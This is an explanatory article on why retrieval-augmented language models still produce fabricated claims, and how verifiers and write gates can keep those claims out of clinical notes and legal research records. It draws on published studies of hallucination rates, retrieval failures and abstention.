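# Why retrieval and verification leave fabricated claims in language-model output, and how systems can limit the damage to records

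## How a grounded system turns a question into a stored record

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, such as answers to questions, summaries and letters. It sometimes produces false or baseless statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations, in the same fluent style as its correct ones. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages in a document collection and the model answers from them. RAG aims to ground the answer, which means making it depend on the supplied sources rather than on what the model learned in training.

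Grounding reduces the problem, but a grounded model can still produce a fabrication, which is a specific claim that it presents as fact although nothing the system received supports it. Many studies call this hallucination, and each counts it differently. A fabrication in a chat window may do little harm, since the person who asked can doubt it or look it up. The same sentence in a medical note or a company database is more serious, because people and programs that had no part in the conversation will treat it as fact. Stored information of that kind is a record, and any person or program that uses it later is a downstream reader.

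### From consultation to record

Suppose a general practitioner sees a patient who has had a cough for three weeks, and an AI assistant called an ambient scribe listens, writes the note and files it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, divides this process into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the note goes into the electronic health record.

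The model's main source is the transcript. Some products also add material from the patient's existing record, which NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists as a usual function. The existing record then serves as the document collection from which a retriever selects passages. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic design. The retriever converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the few passages whose lists are closest to the query's. For the patient with the cough, these might be last year's chest X-ray report and the current medication list.

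The model now receives the transcript, the retrieved passages, and an instruction to write a note. It can also draw on its parametric memory, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusted) without any document. If neither the transcript nor the passages mention smoking, the model should abstain on that part of the note, which means leaving the field empty or writing "not discussed".

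Some systems attach a citation to each statement. "Former smoker" might link to the transcript line where the patient mentioned it. The citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that passage when it produced the claim. A citation can have one property without the other. For example, if the model states something from parametric memory and a later step finds a passage that supports it, the citation is correct but not faithful.

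The verifier, a program or another model, then compares the claims in the draft with the sources and labels them. Its miss rate is the share of unsupported or contradicted claims that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. A write gate then decides whether a claim may enter the record. The gate can also quarantine a doubtful claim instead of admitting or refusing it, storing it apart from the record and marking it as unconfirmed so that nothing downstream treats it as fact. In an ordinary clinic, the doctor acts as both verifier and gate. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of the scribe responsible for checking every note and correcting any inaccuracy before the information enters the record.

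After that, more people and systems use the record. A pharmacist consults the medication list, a hospital specialist opens a referral letter that the scribe produced from the same transcript, and billing or audit software reads the clinical codes. Few of them can check the original conversation, because NHS England allows the clinic to delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary. Provenance, the stored history of a claim, could still help them. It includes the claim's source passage, the model and prompt that produced it, and who approved it.

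A fabrication in a stored record can later be retrieved as a source. At the patient's next visit, the filed note is part of the document collection. Software agents, in which a language model chooses its own next steps, work in much the same way when they save notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. Mishra and colleagues compare this long-term memory to RAG over the agent's own history.

### Why generation does not require a source

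A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. To write a note, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text w₁ … wₙ is the product of p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) over all its tokens.

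The transcript and the retrieved passages enter this calculation only as earlier text. They shift the probabilities, often very strongly, so that the token "three" becomes far more likely after "Cough for" than it would otherwise be. If the draft reaches the heading "Allergies:" and nobody in the room mentioned allergies, the calculation still gives every token a probability, and "none known" may well rank high because it so often follows that heading in clinical notes. No step in the loop checks whether a passage supports the next token. The system produces "none known" the same way it produces "three weeks", and the two look alike in the finished note.

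It would be a mistake to blame the one-token-at-a-time procedure as such. Kalai and colleagues point out that a human speaker also produces one word at a time, and they trace errors to something more general, the fitting of a model to the distribution of a body of text. Their argument turns generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take a mixture made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model as a classifier: call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous statements. Then

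err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A model that cannot distinguish valid statements from errors therefore has to generate errors, unless its calibration is poor.

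For example, each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and no pattern in the data helps the model work out a birthday missing from the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even when the training text contains no errors.

The result holds for base models, meaning models after the first stage of training, when δ tends to be small. Errors are not inevitable in every system. As the same paper notes, a program that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle move a model toward this behavior, but most popular benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing has the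 better expected score. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. A retrieved passage helps with the facts it contains, but for a fact it lacks, the model has the same problem as it did with the birthdays.

### Support and truth

That theory counts falsehoods, but a verifier in a clinic cannot count them directly because it has access only to the transcript and the retrieved passages, not to the truth about the patient. It checks each claim separately. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that can be checked on its own, so "Former smoker, no known allergies" contains two claims.

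*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation for the comparison. A claim c is supported if the reference R provides sufficient evidence for it (R ⊨ c), contradicted if R contradicts it (R ⊨ ¬c), and unsupported if neither holds. Work on summarisation, such as *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), uses the terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination", which correspond roughly to contradicted and unsupported claims, respectively.

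A model's measured hallucination rate depends on which test researchers use. A faithfulness test flags an answer if the reference fails to support any one of its claims. A factual-correctness test flags it only if some claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers and found that automatic labels differed from them substantially. When language models did the labelling, most came closer to the human labels if the prompt specified factual correctness instead of faithfulness. The researchers limit their criticism of faithfulness tests to open-domain quizzes and accept that faithfulness is often the proper target for RAG and summarisation.

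An unsupported claim may be true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly says who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". The date is not in the reference text, but it may be right. Such cases are common. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, cites a 2020 study of summaries in which more than half of the hallucinated entities (names, places and the like) were factual. In a medical record, an unsupported claim is a defect even when it happens to be true. If the scribe writes "non-smoker" for patients whom nobody asked about smoking, it will be right about many of them, but readers of the notes will not be able to tell which ones.

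A supported claim may be false because its source is wrong. O´Kane and colleagues describe a test of ten speech recognition systems on narrated orthodontic records, in which one system transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as a minimum of ten minutes. A note that repeats "ten minutes" matches its transcript, so a verifier that compares the two will pass it. The recording can also contain false information. NHS England notes that a professional might, while the scribe is recording, attribute to the patient a diagnosis that the patient does not have.

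Omission differs from invention in that the output leaves out something relevant that the source contains. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known". The study classed this as an error of commission because the field contained a false statement. An empty field would have been an omission. A pharmacist who finds the field empty may ask the patient about allergies, but one who finds "nil known" has no reason to.

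Counting the two errors takes two denominators. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors look for evidence in the transcript for each of 12,999 sentences in 450 generated notes, and 191 sentences (1.47%) lacked it. For omissions the doctors went through the 49,590 sentences of the transcripts and found 1,712 (3.45%) that were clinically relevant and missing from the notes. One percentage is a share of what the model wrote and the other a share of what people said, so nobody should add them up or rank them against each other. (Several of the authors worked at Tortus AI, a company that makes such scribes, as the 2024 preprint by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues shows.)

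### Rarer inventions and cleaner records

Efforts to reduce fabrication can aim to make invention rarer or to keep inventions out of records. The first aim is measured by the share of generated claims that are invented, and the second by the number of invented claims that enter a record and that readers then rely on. If a system generates N claims, a share f of them is invented, and a share m of the invented ones gets past the verifier and the write gate, then N × f × m invented claims enter the record. How many of those do damage depends on which part of the record they enter. An invented drug allergy can alter prescriptions for years, while an invented remark about the patient's holiday probably alters nothing.

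Better retrieval and better models lower f. Verifiers and write gates lower m and can leave f unchanged. N is easy to forget because published rates divide it out. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences were unsupported. Their notes had about 29 sentences each, so that rate means roughly one unsupported sentence for every two or three notes before any clinician edits them.

Suppose an old assistant wrote 20 claims per note, of which 5% were invented, and its replacement writes 60, of which 3% are invented. The share of invented claims has fallen by two fifths, but the number per note has risen from 1 to 1.8. With the same verifier and gate, 80% more invented claims per note enter the record.

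These products do make notes longer. O'Kane and colleagues found several studies in which clinicians spent less time on their notes after adopting a scribe, even though the notes grew. They leave unresolved whether the extra text contains anything clinically useful.

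## When retrieval returns missing, partial or conflicting evidence

When a system answers from documents, retrieval often gives the model the wrong passages or too few of them. The basic design does not detect this, because the retriever passes on the closest matches whether or not they contain the answer.

### How a passage reaches the model

*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) describes, step by step, a retrieval pipeline built to answer citizens' questions from the statutes and decrees that Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance administers. The study used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the ministry, each with an expert's reply.

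The system first splits the documents into passages. Kim and Lee split the laws by article and kept each article's subdivisions together, which gave 41,389 passages. A split in the wrong place can change what a passage means. Suppose a hospital letter lists the illnesses of a patient's relatives, and the heading "Father" falls at the end of one passage while "type 2 diabetes, diagnosed at 52" opens the next. A model that receives only the second passage may write diabetes into the patient's own history, and a verifier given the same passage will find support for that false claim.

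Next, the system compares the question with every passage. Dense retrieval turns both into vectors (the lists of numbers described earlier) and measures the angle between them, so it can match texts that share a meaning but few words. BM25, a keyword formula, scores a passage higher if it contains words from the question, and adjusts for the passage's length. Kim and Lee tried each method alone and a hybrid that took 70% of its candidates from dense retrieval and 30% from BM25.

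Any of these methods can select a passage that resembles the question but is irrelevant to it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, the preprint of a Stanford study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a legal term that sounds similar but has a different meaning.

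Many systems therefore add a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the pair. Kim and Lee's retriever kept 200 candidates, the reranker sorted them, and only the top 20 went to the language model, so a useful passage ranked 21st would not reach it. With the hybrid method, the standard reranker raised the average share of expert-cited provisions in the top 20 from 17% to 29%.

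If the collection has no answer, the retriever still returns whatever is nearest. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. They think the match probably came from the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and from the word "judge", which appears nine times in the roughly 900-word order.

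Outdated documents are a problem for a similar reason. The text of a judgment is just as similar to a question after a higher court overrules it as before. Last year's medication list also looks very much like this year's.

The losses at these steps compound. Suppose a clinic's documents answer 98% of its staff's questions, and the retriever finds the right passage for 90% of those. Out of 1,000 questions, 20 have no answer in the documents and the retriever misses the answer to 98 of the other 980, so 118 reach the model without their answer. Filling every gap in the documents would reduce the 118 to 100, while a perfect retriever would reduce it to 20. The number that lead to fabrications depends on how often the model abstains.

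### Everyday questions and formal documents

Ninety percent is generous for some collections. For 52% to 56% of Kim and Lee's questions, the top 200 passages included none of the provisions that the ministry's experts had cited. Citizens described their situation in everyday words, and the statutes use technical ones. (Kim and Lee had also removed questions that named a law, which made the task harder. A provision that the experts did not cite may sometimes have been useful too, so the share of questions with nothing helpful was probably somewhat lower.)

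Retrieval improved the answers slightly. GPT-4o, one of the two language models in the study, matched the expert's conclusion and reasoning on 10.4% of questions without documents and on 12.5% to 13.8% with them. Its share of incorrect answers fell from 48.5% to between 41% and 43%.

It is hard to tell how much EXAONE-3.5, a model optimised for Korean, improved. Its incorrect answers fell more, from 58.6% to between 24% and 28%, but most of that drop was offset by a rise in inconclusive answers, from 32% to about 61%. GPT-4o, which also acted as the judge, compared each answer with the expert's twice, in both orders, and the answer counted as inconclusive if the two verdicts differed.

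To find out which part of retrieval mattered, Kim and Lee combined three retrieval methods, two rerankers and the two models into 12 configurations. For each they fitted a regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ · Recall@200 + β₂ · NDCG@20

P is the probability of a given outcome, such as a correct answer. Recall@200 is the share of expert-cited provisions that appear among the 200 candidates, and NDCG@20 scores, from 0 to 1, how close those provisions are to the top of the final 20. For GPT-4o, a higher NDCG@20 was associated with significantly fewer incorrect answers in all six configurations. Higher recall was mostly associated with more incorrect answers, and Kim and Lee conclude that retrieving more can make answers worse by overloading the model.

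The conclusion is doubtful in that form. Only 4 of the 36 recall coefficients are significant, and about two would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The model also received 20 passages in every configuration, so higher recall among the 200 candidates did not increase the number of passages it received. The evidence that ranking matters is much stronger.

### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

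Vendors of legal research software promised a lot from RAG, including "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, the journal version of the Stanford study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three products against those promises and compared them with GPT-4 working without documents. The products date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so the results are out of date.

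The team wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could select questions by their results. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. The team scored every answer by hand. Another labeller rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original score on 85% of them. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is broader than fabrication because it includes answers that accurately repeat an overruled case.

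| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all answers** | | | |
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete (refused, or without citations) | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| **Contributing causes, as a share of hallucinated answers** | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
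| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on the law and technology website LLRX. All three products hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by not answering. Direct answers from it and the Westlaw tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more opportunities for error.

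The causes are less certain than the rates. The products listed the documents they had retrieved but did not show which parts went to the model, so Magesh and colleagues had to infer the causes. The counts are also small. Since 17% of 202 is about 34 answers, the 47% for Lexis+ AI represents about 16. The team deliberately chose hard questions and does not present the rates as estimates for lawyers' ordinary queries.

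LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution with the study because of its age. A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, put 200 US legal questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT in July 2025. Counting only the questions each tool responded to, the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%.

We cannot tell from these figures whether the 2024 products have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were absent. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vals AI told each tool which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the harder parts of retrieval.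 Even so, average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT scored higher than the specialist tools for its sources only on questions that needed the latest information. It searches the open web, whereas the specialist tools often search only their own databases.

### Relevant but insufficient passages

A passage can be on the right topic and still not contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the context, meaning the text that the model receives, sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille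 at the weekend.

The definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a program can apply it in live use, when nobody knows the answer. For the same reason, a context with a false answer also counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used it to label three larger question sets. In Musique, where each answer requires several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context. Increasing the context length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference to the share with sufficient context.

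The larger models in the study (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024) did well when the context was sufficient, though they still gave some wrong answers. When the context was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but they still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model combined one fact from the passage with others from its parametric memory. Such answers count as correct on a benchmark, but in a medical note they would still be unsupported.

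Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decline is welcome, since the documents answered many of the questions. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of context also makes a model more confident.

Making a system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would also discard the correct answers it gives in those cases. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence rating, and let the system answer only when the combined score was above a chosen threshold. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. For one pairing of model and question set, the label gave no improvement over the confidence rating alone.

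### When sources disagree

Under the same definition, a context that contains two conflicting answers is insufficient unless it also contains a way to choose between them. The information needed to choose is often outside the text. A supreme court outranks an appeal court, and a new medication list replaces an old one, but a similarity score does not reflect a court's rank or a list's date.

Lexis+ AI, for instance, answered that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled the standard of causation for a type of employment claim, and it cited decisions on both sides. Magesh and colleagues explain that one of these was the most recent controlling case and the others were older rulings by lower courts, so the law was settled even though the decisions disagreed.

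The Westlaw tool made a different error with a rule about courts of equity. It stated an exception without a citation, using wording from a Missouri decision that a higher court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may have written the statement first and added citations afterwards, leaving out cases that its database flagged as bad law. Readers would then see the claim without the citation that could have led them to the flag.

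A retrieved document can also conflict with what the model learned in training, and no rule in the basic procedure gives the document priority. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a general legal rule it saw very often in training, even when the retrieved text contains an exception.

One of their cases fits this explanation. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" standard still applied to state abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model may have relied on older law from its training, or it may equally have received only the paragraphs that described the old standard. An outsider cannot tell which.

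Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity in a controlled experiment by creating the conflict deliberately. Joren and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that replaced a name in a passage with a wrong one, or had a language model write a new passage supporting the wrong name. If the experimenters know what the model answers without the passage, they can see whether it keeps that answer or follows the passage.

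When a retrieved document conflicts with what a model learned in training, either can be wrong. This month's guideline should override training that ended a year ago, but a model may correctly reject an old or mistaken passage. Benchmarks can penalise a model for following the document. Joren and colleagues found that some answers were marked wrong because the passage disagreed with the official answer. For a record, it is still safer to follow the document or report the disagreement, because a later reader can check the document but not the model's weights.

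### How much better retrieval could fix

Many of these failures are arguably engineering problems. The simplest systems search once, using the user's own words, before the model has worked anything out. One question in Joren and colleagues' data asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed actresses but not their roles in the series. A second search, using the actress's name, might well find the role. Mishra and colleagues describe systems that search repeatedly, basing each new query on the previous results. In such a system, a sufficiency check could trigger another search when the retrieved text isn't enough to answer the question.

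When a model searches repeatedly, it writes each follow-up query from text that includes its own intermediate conclusions, so an early mistake can misdirect every later search.

The Stanford figures put a rough upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve. Suppose it removed every hallucination to which poor retrieval or inapplicable authority contributed. For Lexis+ AI, that is at most 85% of the hallucinated answers (47% + 38%), leaving 2% to 3% of all answers hallucinated. For the Westlaw tool, it is at most 43%, leaving about 19%. Both remainders are minimums because the sums count answers with both causes twice.

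Many of the remaining errors are misreadings of retrieved text. In one answer, the Westlaw tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The tool had found the relevant passage, but that passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

The frequency of such misreadings is harder to establish. In Kim and Lee's study, the judge attributed about 72% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpretation and 27% to retrieval. But the judge had only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved passages. Its low figure for retrieval is also hard to reconcile with the finding that more than half of the questions had no expert-cited provision among their 200 candidates.

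Better search also cannot find a document that does not exist. A court may not have decided the point yet, or nobody may have asked the patient about smoking. Even a perfect retriever would return mistaken notes from earlier visits, including notes that an AI assistant partly invented, as reliably as correct ones.

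## What models add to the documents they are given

Even when retrieval works, an answer can contain claims that are not in the retrieved passages. The model may distort or embellish an answer that the documents contain, or supply one when they contain none. Researchers test these two cases with different tasks and different ways of counting.

### When the documents contain the answer

Suppose the patient with the cough tells the doctor that she took "some ibuprofen for a few days". If the note reads "ibuprofen 400 mg three times daily for five days", the drug is right, but the model invented the dose, the frequency and the exact duration. If it reads "takes ibuprofen regularly", the model has changed a short course into ongoing use. A clinician who remembers her mentioning ibuprofen may well approve either version.

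Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source, even when the context is relevant. The work took place at Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software and has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023.

The leaderboard uses summarisation as a stand-in for answering from documents. In November 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 unpublished ones from ten fields, including medicine and law. Some are 32,000 tokens long. Each model receives one article at a time, with instructions to summarise it in under a fifth of its length, using only the information in it and inferring nothing. If the text is unusable, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence.

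HHEM, one of the detection models that Vectara sells, then scores the summary from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the article. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and their share of all summaries is the hallucination rate. (HHEM itself makes mistakes.) The leaderboard excludes refusals from the rate and lists them separately, so readers can see when a model's rate is low because it declined the hard articles.

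When the new version came out, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures describe late 2025. The rates were also much higher than on the old articles, which were generally shorter and easier.

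Surprisingly, some of the strongest models did worse than a small one. Vectara describes several of them as "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, but does not explain why they did worse. They may infer more, and because the prompt forbids inference, a sensible deduction may count against a model just as an invented date does. Or they may write longer summaries, which leave more room for error.

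Rates were higher for complex texts, such as a technical manual on how a processor starts up, than for simple ones, and they generally rose with the length of the article. Part of the rise with length may come from how errors are counted, because a longer article allows a longer summary, and one unsupported sentence can be enough to fail the whole summary. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a 10-sentence summary contains an error about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and a 50-sentence summary about 40% of the time, even though the model is equally reliable per sentence.

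In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, 1.47% of sentences were unsupported, and there were about 29 sentences per note. If the errors fell at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one unsupported sentence. The texts, judges and lengths all differ from those behind GPT-5's much lower figure on the leaderboard, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the scribe was less reliable.

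The design of language models allows what they learned in training to override a supplied document. Nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier text, including the supplied documents. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and appear to store much of the model's factual knowledge in their weights. Both kinds add their output to the same list of numbers, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the total. If the transcript favours "three weeks" and the training text favours "two weeks", the stronger contribution usually determines the output.

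This account explains how a model can override a passage, but it does not predict which passages a model will override. It fits the ibuprofen example well. The transcript names the drug but gives no dose, so the model supplies a number from patterns in its training text, which is a small-scale case of filling in an answer the document lacks.

### When the documents contain no answer

To test how models handle missing answers, researchers must be certain that the answers are missing. With real documents, somebody has to read all of them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this by generating leases from a database. A program fills the database with invented landlords, tenants, addresses and rents, and templates turn the entries into leases that vary in tone, layout and standard clauses. No language model writes the text. The database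 holds every fact in the collection, so a program can also mark the answers without a human or a model as judge.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used this method on 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models ranged from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters (weights). The study put the documents directly into the context, so a poor retriever could not have caused the errors.

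Some of the questions asked for a fact in one document, and others asked for a total or a comparison across several. A third group consisted of trap questions. Some of these asked about an entity, such as a landlord, that appears nowhere in the collection. Others asked about an optional detail that a particular document lacks. The right response to a trap question is that the documents do not contain the answer, and the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong. (The paper often describes this rate as if it covered only non-existent entities. The missing details are closer to the case of a patient whom nobody asked about smoking, and the published rates do not separate them.)

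| Length of the context | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 0 |

These are best-case rates, because Roig chose the settings under which each model fabricated least. Even so, the median model fabricated answers to about 25% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens.

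The bottom row covers only the 11 models that ran at 200,000 tokens. Five of the seven best models at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, were not among them, so the finding that every model exceeded 10% partly reflects which models could take part.

The rise within individual models is better evidence. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but by very different amounts. Qwen3 Next went from 7.0% to 10.3%, while GLM 4.6 went from 7.0% to 69.5%. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 still found 58% of the facts that were present, so it had not simply stopped working. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for 7.

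Some developers skip retrieval and put a whole collection into the context, since many models now accept very long inputs. These results are a reason to send only the relevant passages, even when everything would fit, and to test a model at the input length it will be used with.

### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

The study found that models with similar skill at locating facts can differ widely in how often they invent them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air scored 90.2% and 91.5% on finding a fact in a document, but on trap questions Llama fabricated 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%.

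To answer an ordinary question, a model needs to find the passage that best matches it. To reject a trap question, whose answer is not in the documents, the model must also recognise that the best match does not answer it. A program that always answered from the closest match could get every ordinary question right and every trap question wrong, while one that always replied "not in the documents" would do the reverse. A benchmark with only answerable questions therefore cannot distinguish a careful model from one that never declines to answer.

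Across the 35 models at 32,000 tokens, the published scores for finding facts and for fabrication have a correlation of about −0.7, so models that find more facts tend to invent fewer. Roig therefore goes too far in calling the two abilities "weakly correlated". The main exceptions are among models that found over 90% of the facts, whose fabrication rates ranged from 1% to 50%.

Roig also concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training and depends more on a model's family than on its size. The evidence on families is mixed, because rates also varied widely within them. The largest Llama 3.1 model fabricated on 26.5% of trap questions, the middle one on 49.5% and the smallest on 40.0%. GLM 4.7 fabricated on 16.3%, against 1.2% for GLM 4.5. Training is still a plausible cause, but Roig did not examine how developers trained any of these models.

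Setting the temperature to zero is a common precaution, but it does not stop fabrication. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. At temperature zero and 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 235B-A22B still fabricated on 20% to 23% of trap questions, depending on the hardware, because the invented answer was often the most likely one.

Roig argues that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the count behind this claim favours zero if anything. One of the three higher temperatures tested gave the lowest rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. If temperature made no difference, one of the three would do so in about 68, since the study tested only one other temperature, zero. However, with long documents, some models got stuck in endless repetition much more often at zero than at higher temperatures.

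The study is also limited because its documents are artificial and in English, it tested no proprietary models, and nobody has replicated its results with another framework. In an earlier paper, Roig claims only that a system that cannot extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones, and notes that success on synthetic documents does not guarantee success on real ones.

### Answers from memory in commercial products

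A model's parametric memory can't supply correct answers about invented leases, but it often can about public facts. A test on public facts that counts only wrong answers therefore misses answers that are true but unsupported by the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) presents a way to count them. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, then loaded all 1,000 documents into each of three commercial RAG products.

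When they checked the documents, they found that the answers to 18 questions were not in the collection. They kept these questions as "canaries". Any answer to a canary, true or false, must come from somewhere other than the documents. Each product answered all the questions three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product.

OpenAI's product ran on GPT-5.4, Google's on Gemini 3 Flash and CustomGPT.ai's on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also answered the questions without documents. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote.

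| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai | GPT-5.4 without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Correct, when it answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| Canary trials answered | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | not applicable |
| Of those, factually correct | 6 | 33 | 6 | not applicable |

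Retrieval had by far the largest effect, cutting wrong answers from about 56% of questions to 2% or 3%. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers had collected a document for each question and 98% of those documents contained the answer. In Kim and Lee's study of Korean law, by contrast, for more than half of the questions the search found none of the provisions that experts had cited.

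The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in how often they did. The Gemini product responded to nearly every canary, even though it was instructed to stay within the documents and given wording for declining. The OpenAI product had the same instructions. CustomGPT.ai's platform could not accept them with each request, although its product still declined most often.

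All 53 of Gemini's canary answers would be defects in a record, although 33 were true and an ordinary benchmark would give a point for each. The 20 false answers made up 22% of Gemini's wrong answers, even though canaries were only 1.8% of its trials.

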